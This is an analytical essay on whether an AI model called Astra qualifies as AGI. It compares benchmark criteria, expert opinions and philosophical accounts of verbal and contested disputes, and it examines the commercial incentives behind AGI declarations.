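The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and nobody had evaluated Astra on some of the proposed parts of general intelligence. For Turing's imitation game, it had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

It also warned against giving Astra credit for another system's work. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped formalise and check it. If one system can find proofs and another can fill in spreadsheets, it doesn't follow that either can do both.

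The table below applies five criteria to Astra, using the scores and pass mark in the Society's review and the evidence in earlier sections. "Not tested" means nobody has made the measurement the criterion requires.

| Criterion | Requirement | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic work | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows | Not tested |
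| Learning test | Learn ARC-AGI-3's games in as few actions as people | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, with its earlier reasoning preserved | Met for these games; not tested for every skill a human can acquire |
| Ability profile | Full marks for all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities | GPT-5 scored 57%; no full profile of Astra | Not tested |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Succeed at eight out of ten | Marcus thinks it might manage one or two | Not met |
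| Theory first | Show that Astra has the mechanisms that produce general intelligence | No agreed theory of those mechanisms | Not tested, and nobody can test it yet |

The first verdict is "not tested" rather than "not met" because the Charter doesn't specify how to count work.

The ten tasks come from a bet that Marcus made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. In outline, the tasks are to:

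- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging biographies without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
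- make scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize
- translate mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that software can check

They regarded success on eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. That is a very high standard, because three of the tasks call for prize-winning work, and a system can't reach eight without doing at least one of those, which hardly any human has done.

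When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a physics forum discussion, reproduces his comment. By 6 September, according to Diario TI, he thought Astra might succeed at one or two. The most likely are probably video games, given Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, and translating proofs. But Marcus is a party to the bet, and his estimate would be more convincing if an independent judge had tested Astra on the tasks.

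At least one outside organisation, the consultancy Forrester, says AGI has arrived. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* applies criteria that Forrester published in August 2025, which define AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building its own tools. The lowest of its four stages, "competent" AGI, only has to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. Forrester thinks Astra has reached this stage, though only just, because it wrote its own code libraries while playing unfamiliar games. But a system that works in one domain under close supervision falls short of the Charter's "highly autonomous systems", and it is odd to call it general.

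Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, comes closest to putting theory first. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that she doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no sufficiently stable definition or construct to judge it by. She calls this "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". Her argument is a good reason to withhold judgement on Astra, but not to conclude that it isn't AGI, since that would also require a standard.

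### AGI in 2023, or not quite yet

Others think AGI arrived well before Astra. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" (2023) that the language models of the time already had AGI's most important features. They compared those models to ENIAC, built in 1945, which people still recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though later ones are better in every way. Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues take the same view in the 2026 *Nature* commentary that Salvaggio criticises, and point out that no person is good at everything either.

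Results from Turing's own test give this view some support. In "Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a human and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. That is better than Turing's game requires, though longer conversations or more expert judges might well have changed the result.

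Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a model newer than Astra, before its public launch. In his newsletter One Useful Thing, he called it "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". He counts an AI as AGI if it matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer.

The model wrote six games for a tiny keyboard, although he knew of no public instructions for programming it. It also wrote a business plan that would have impressed him from a team of his MBA students. Then it chose a question in entrepreneurship research, found the data and wrote a paper. On a first reading, he thought the paper was better than what he expects from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism by adding an analysis and never cut anything. When he asked it to recreate a famous literature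 course, its first version was accurate but dull, and it identified the problem only after he complained.

Mollick's definition excludes physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs, so the standard the model fell short of is fairly narrow. His evidence is his own impression, as an experienced user, of tasks he chose. He stopped the business experiment before finding out whether the model could run the company, and no human had fully checked the research.

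*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, compares definitions of AGI more systematically. It groups them by what each counts as an achievement, then examines which groups support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition measures | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|
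| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Place on a scale of capability levels | No |
| Profile of psychological abilities | No |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided for lack of evidence |
| Nothing, because it rejects a yes-or-no verdict | No answer |

Only the performance-based group supported the claim, which is unsurprising because the claim is that performance is what matters. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, grouped them and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that others would have to apply the method independently to validate it. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, before Astra. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 might change the verdict for learning new skills, but someone would still have to decide whether a set of games is enough.

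### Banning the word

In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers suggested a way to find out how much of a dispute is about a word. The two sides stop using the word and its synonyms, then try to state what they disagree about. If they still have the vocabulary to describe the facts but can't find a disagreement, the dispute was purely verbal.

William James gave a classic example of a purely verbal dispute. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel clinging to the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Without the phrase "go round", one side can say that he passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, and the other that he never passes from its front to its side to its back. Each side can accept the other's description, so no disagreement remains.

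The psychologist Anna Ivanova told IEEE Spectrum about a panel on which one speaker said that AGI might never happen and another said that it already had. To apply Chalmers's test, the two speakers would have to stop using "general intelligence" and "human-level" as well as "AGI", or the same argument would continue under another name.

Much of the dispute then disappears. Agüera y Arcas says that language models can take on an open-ended range of tasks, and Bach says that they need far more text and computing power than a truly intelligent system would. Both can be right, and neither seems to deny the facts the other relies on. They no longer have to argue about whether AGI arrived in 2023, 2026 or not at all. Similarly, people who disagree about whether AGI includes physical work can agree that Astra can't repair a car.

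Forrester also disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues less than their use of "AGI" suggests. Forrester says that what Astra learns in a session "dies with the run", but still gives the model a pass for learning. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition excludes any system that can't store long-term memories. The two groups could therefore agree about what Astra remembers between sessions and still disagree about whether to call it an AGI.

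One question that remains after the ban is whether a model can keep learning over a long period by taking notes. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a model stores its memories in its parameters or on a scratchpad is a detail, and that the scratchpad has worked far better than people expected. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such substitutes to struggle with experience that builds up over days or weeks. A company could test this by giving a model with notes and a new hire the same job for three months, then comparing how many of their first-week mistakes each still makes.

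People can also mean different things by "reliable". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testing firm Artificial Analysis also found a large improvement, but its rates were 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. The firm's main measure of hallucination has covered only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, which probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a model answers 92 questions out of 100 correctly, gives wrong answers to four and admits that it doesn't know the other four. Its hallucination rate is 4% of all the questions, but 50% of those it fails to answer correctly. People who argue about whether Astra is "reliable" may therefore need to drop the word and say which rate they mean.

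The figures are also in question. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, criticised OpenAI for revising some published results after the launch. OpenAI changed the reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. Better documentation could settle this disagreement because it is about evidence.

A third question is whether Astra's skill at learning games transfers to very different tasks. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Testers can look for such failures without using the word "AGI". But Brockman could agree with Walsh's prediction and still say that a few such failures don't matter in a system that can do so much else. They would then disagree about how much the failures matter, which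 more testing might not settle.

Chalmers's test may also fail for very basic concepts. He accepted that two people might be unable to restate a dispute because no simpler words exist for what they are arguing about. Consciousness may be one of these concepts. If someone uses "AGI" to mean a conscious machine, banning the word still leaves the serious question of whether Astra is conscious, and none of the five criteria in the first table would help to answer it.

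### Concepts that people never stop contesting

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956) that people can disagree endlessly about some concepts without being confused or badly informed. His examples included art and democracy. People usually mean it as praise when they call a country democratic, but they rank the elements of democracy differently. One person may care most about citizens' power to remove a government, and another about equality among citizens. Each knows that the other uses the word differently, and defends their own use against the other's. For a concept to be essentially contested, Gallie also required that all sides accept the authority of an original example, and that their rivalry plausibly helps to maintain or develop what was good about it.

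AGI fits part of this description. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that "intelligence" expresses approval, has many components and can change to cover new cases, and that its rival users know others contest it. The paper doesn't settle whether these users share an original example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but LeCun and his co-authors deny that human intelligence is general.

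If Gallie is right, more evidence about what machines can do won't end the dispute by itself, and the response to Astra is consistent with that. But few people would deny that a machine was an AGI if it could learn any job as quickly as a person, remember it for years and make no more mistakes than a careful colleague, apart from those who also require a body or consciousness. Most of the argument is about uneven systems like Astra, and it could fade if developers add the abilities these systems lack. Organisations have also managed without the concept when they needed to. OpenAI and Microsoft replaced their AGI trigger with dates, and it is hard to imagine a country settling an argument about democracy that way.

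### Bargaining over how to use a word

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell gave a different account in "Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms" (2013). They argued that two people who mean different things by a word can still genuinely disagree, if each uses the word to advocate how it should be used. They call this metalinguistic negotiation. In one of their examples, people argue about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both sides know how fast the horse ran, but they disagree about whether "athlete" should cover horses, which matters to them because people honour great athletes.

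The argument about whether Secretariat counts as an athlete could decide whether a horse takes a human's place on a list of the century's greatest athletes, even if it might look verbal by Chalmers's test. Chalmers accepted that a dispute about a word can be important when something depends on the word.

Forrester provides the clearest evidence that people bargain over "AGI" in this way. Under the heading "Change The Label, Change Your Plans", it tells readers to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard instead of "frontier model", and says this should change what their next planning meeting is about. The new label adds no facts about Astra, and Forrester recommends it for its effect on what readers will do.

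Critics also argue about what "AGI" should mean. Forrester quotes Marcus's description of Huang's post as an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", which is a complaint about who gets to set the meaning. Johnson objects that the Charter's definition favours productivity over care, responsibility and ethical judgement, and asks why economic value should define the threshold at all.

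This explanation doesn't cover everyone. Walsh was predicting what Astra would fail to do, and a single counterexample search could count for or against him. The dispute also grew louder in September, although neither OpenAI's contract with Microsoft nor any major law depended on the term "AGI" by then. A supporter can reply that the term still influences investors, voters and students choosing a career. On Plunkett and Sundell's account, speakers can also negotiate without realising it, so the explanation is hard to refute by asking people what they are doing.

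A survey could indirectly test whether experts use the word "AGI" to influence what happens and not just to describe a system. Researchers could show experts the same results for an unnamed system, then tell half of them that calling it AGI would bring in strict safety rules and the other half that doing so would trigger a large payment to its developer. Noticeably different verdicts from the two groups would indicate that the expected consequences affected how they used the word.

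### Thresholds that rise and fall

A simpler explanation is that people keep changing the standard. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is often credited with the joke that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Musser says the field used to keep humans and machines apart by redrawing the boundary between them after every advance, but that the leading AI laboratories are now trying to remove it.

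Forrester accuses critics of continuing to raise the threshold for AGI. It points out that Marcus helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, but answered Huang with the ten tasks, some of which look more like superintelligence. The dates don't support the charge that he raised his standard after Astra succeeded. He and Brundage chose the tasks at the end of 2024, and the definition came out in October 2025. He did, though, have two published standards to choose from, and he used the one that includes Nobel-level science.

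Other people have lowered the threshold. Most definitions no longer include physical tasks, a change Science News links to slow progress in robotics. Mollick leaves out most actual jobs, and Forrester's lowest stage allows close supervision. Lower standards make it easier to announce AGI, but they can also be honest attempts to describe what a researcher wants to study.

Raising a standard can be reasonable as well, as it was after chess programs won without being able to do anything else.

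Moving thresholds can't be the main reason for the disagreement about Astra, because most of the criteria people applied to it already existed. OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, Marcus and Brundage set their tasks in 2024, and both Forrester and Hendrycks et al. published definitions in 2025. Before Astra, ARC Prize had said that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI. Even as originally written, these criteria lead to different conclusions about the model. The history of moving thresholds may better explain why each side suspects the other of cheating.

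### Who gains from the announcement

Huang's company sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and Fortune reports that Marcus asked whether this gave Huang a financial incentive to declare AGI. The declaration was Huang's second in 2026, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says companies such as OpenAI revived interest in AGI in the 2010s and later made the term central to their marketing. Siegler thinks Brockman was also using it for marketing. Altman recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" in a podcast that Information Age quotes.

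Commercial interest is a good explanation for why the claims came at or just after a product launch. It may also explain why neither man defined AGI, since a company that promises something specific can fail to deliver it.

Commercial interests don't fully explain the disagreement. Brockman and Altman have similar interests but gave different answers. Under its original contract with Microsoft, OpenAI stood to gain a great deal by declaring AGI, but it never did. Agüera y Arcas works for Google, but a commercial motive doesn't explain why Norvig, Chen and other academics reach similar conclusions, or why Walsh and Johnson reject them. Searle and his critics were already arguing about what a program's success could prove in 1980, when far less money depended on the answer.

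The critics have interests of their own. Marcus has a bet and a long public record as a sceptic to defend, and Forrester, which criticises both him and Huang, sells a report on AGI. A motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false, but it does affect who should judge it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues this with the example of a safety standard written by the company it regulates, which people would have reason to distrust even if its technical content were sound.
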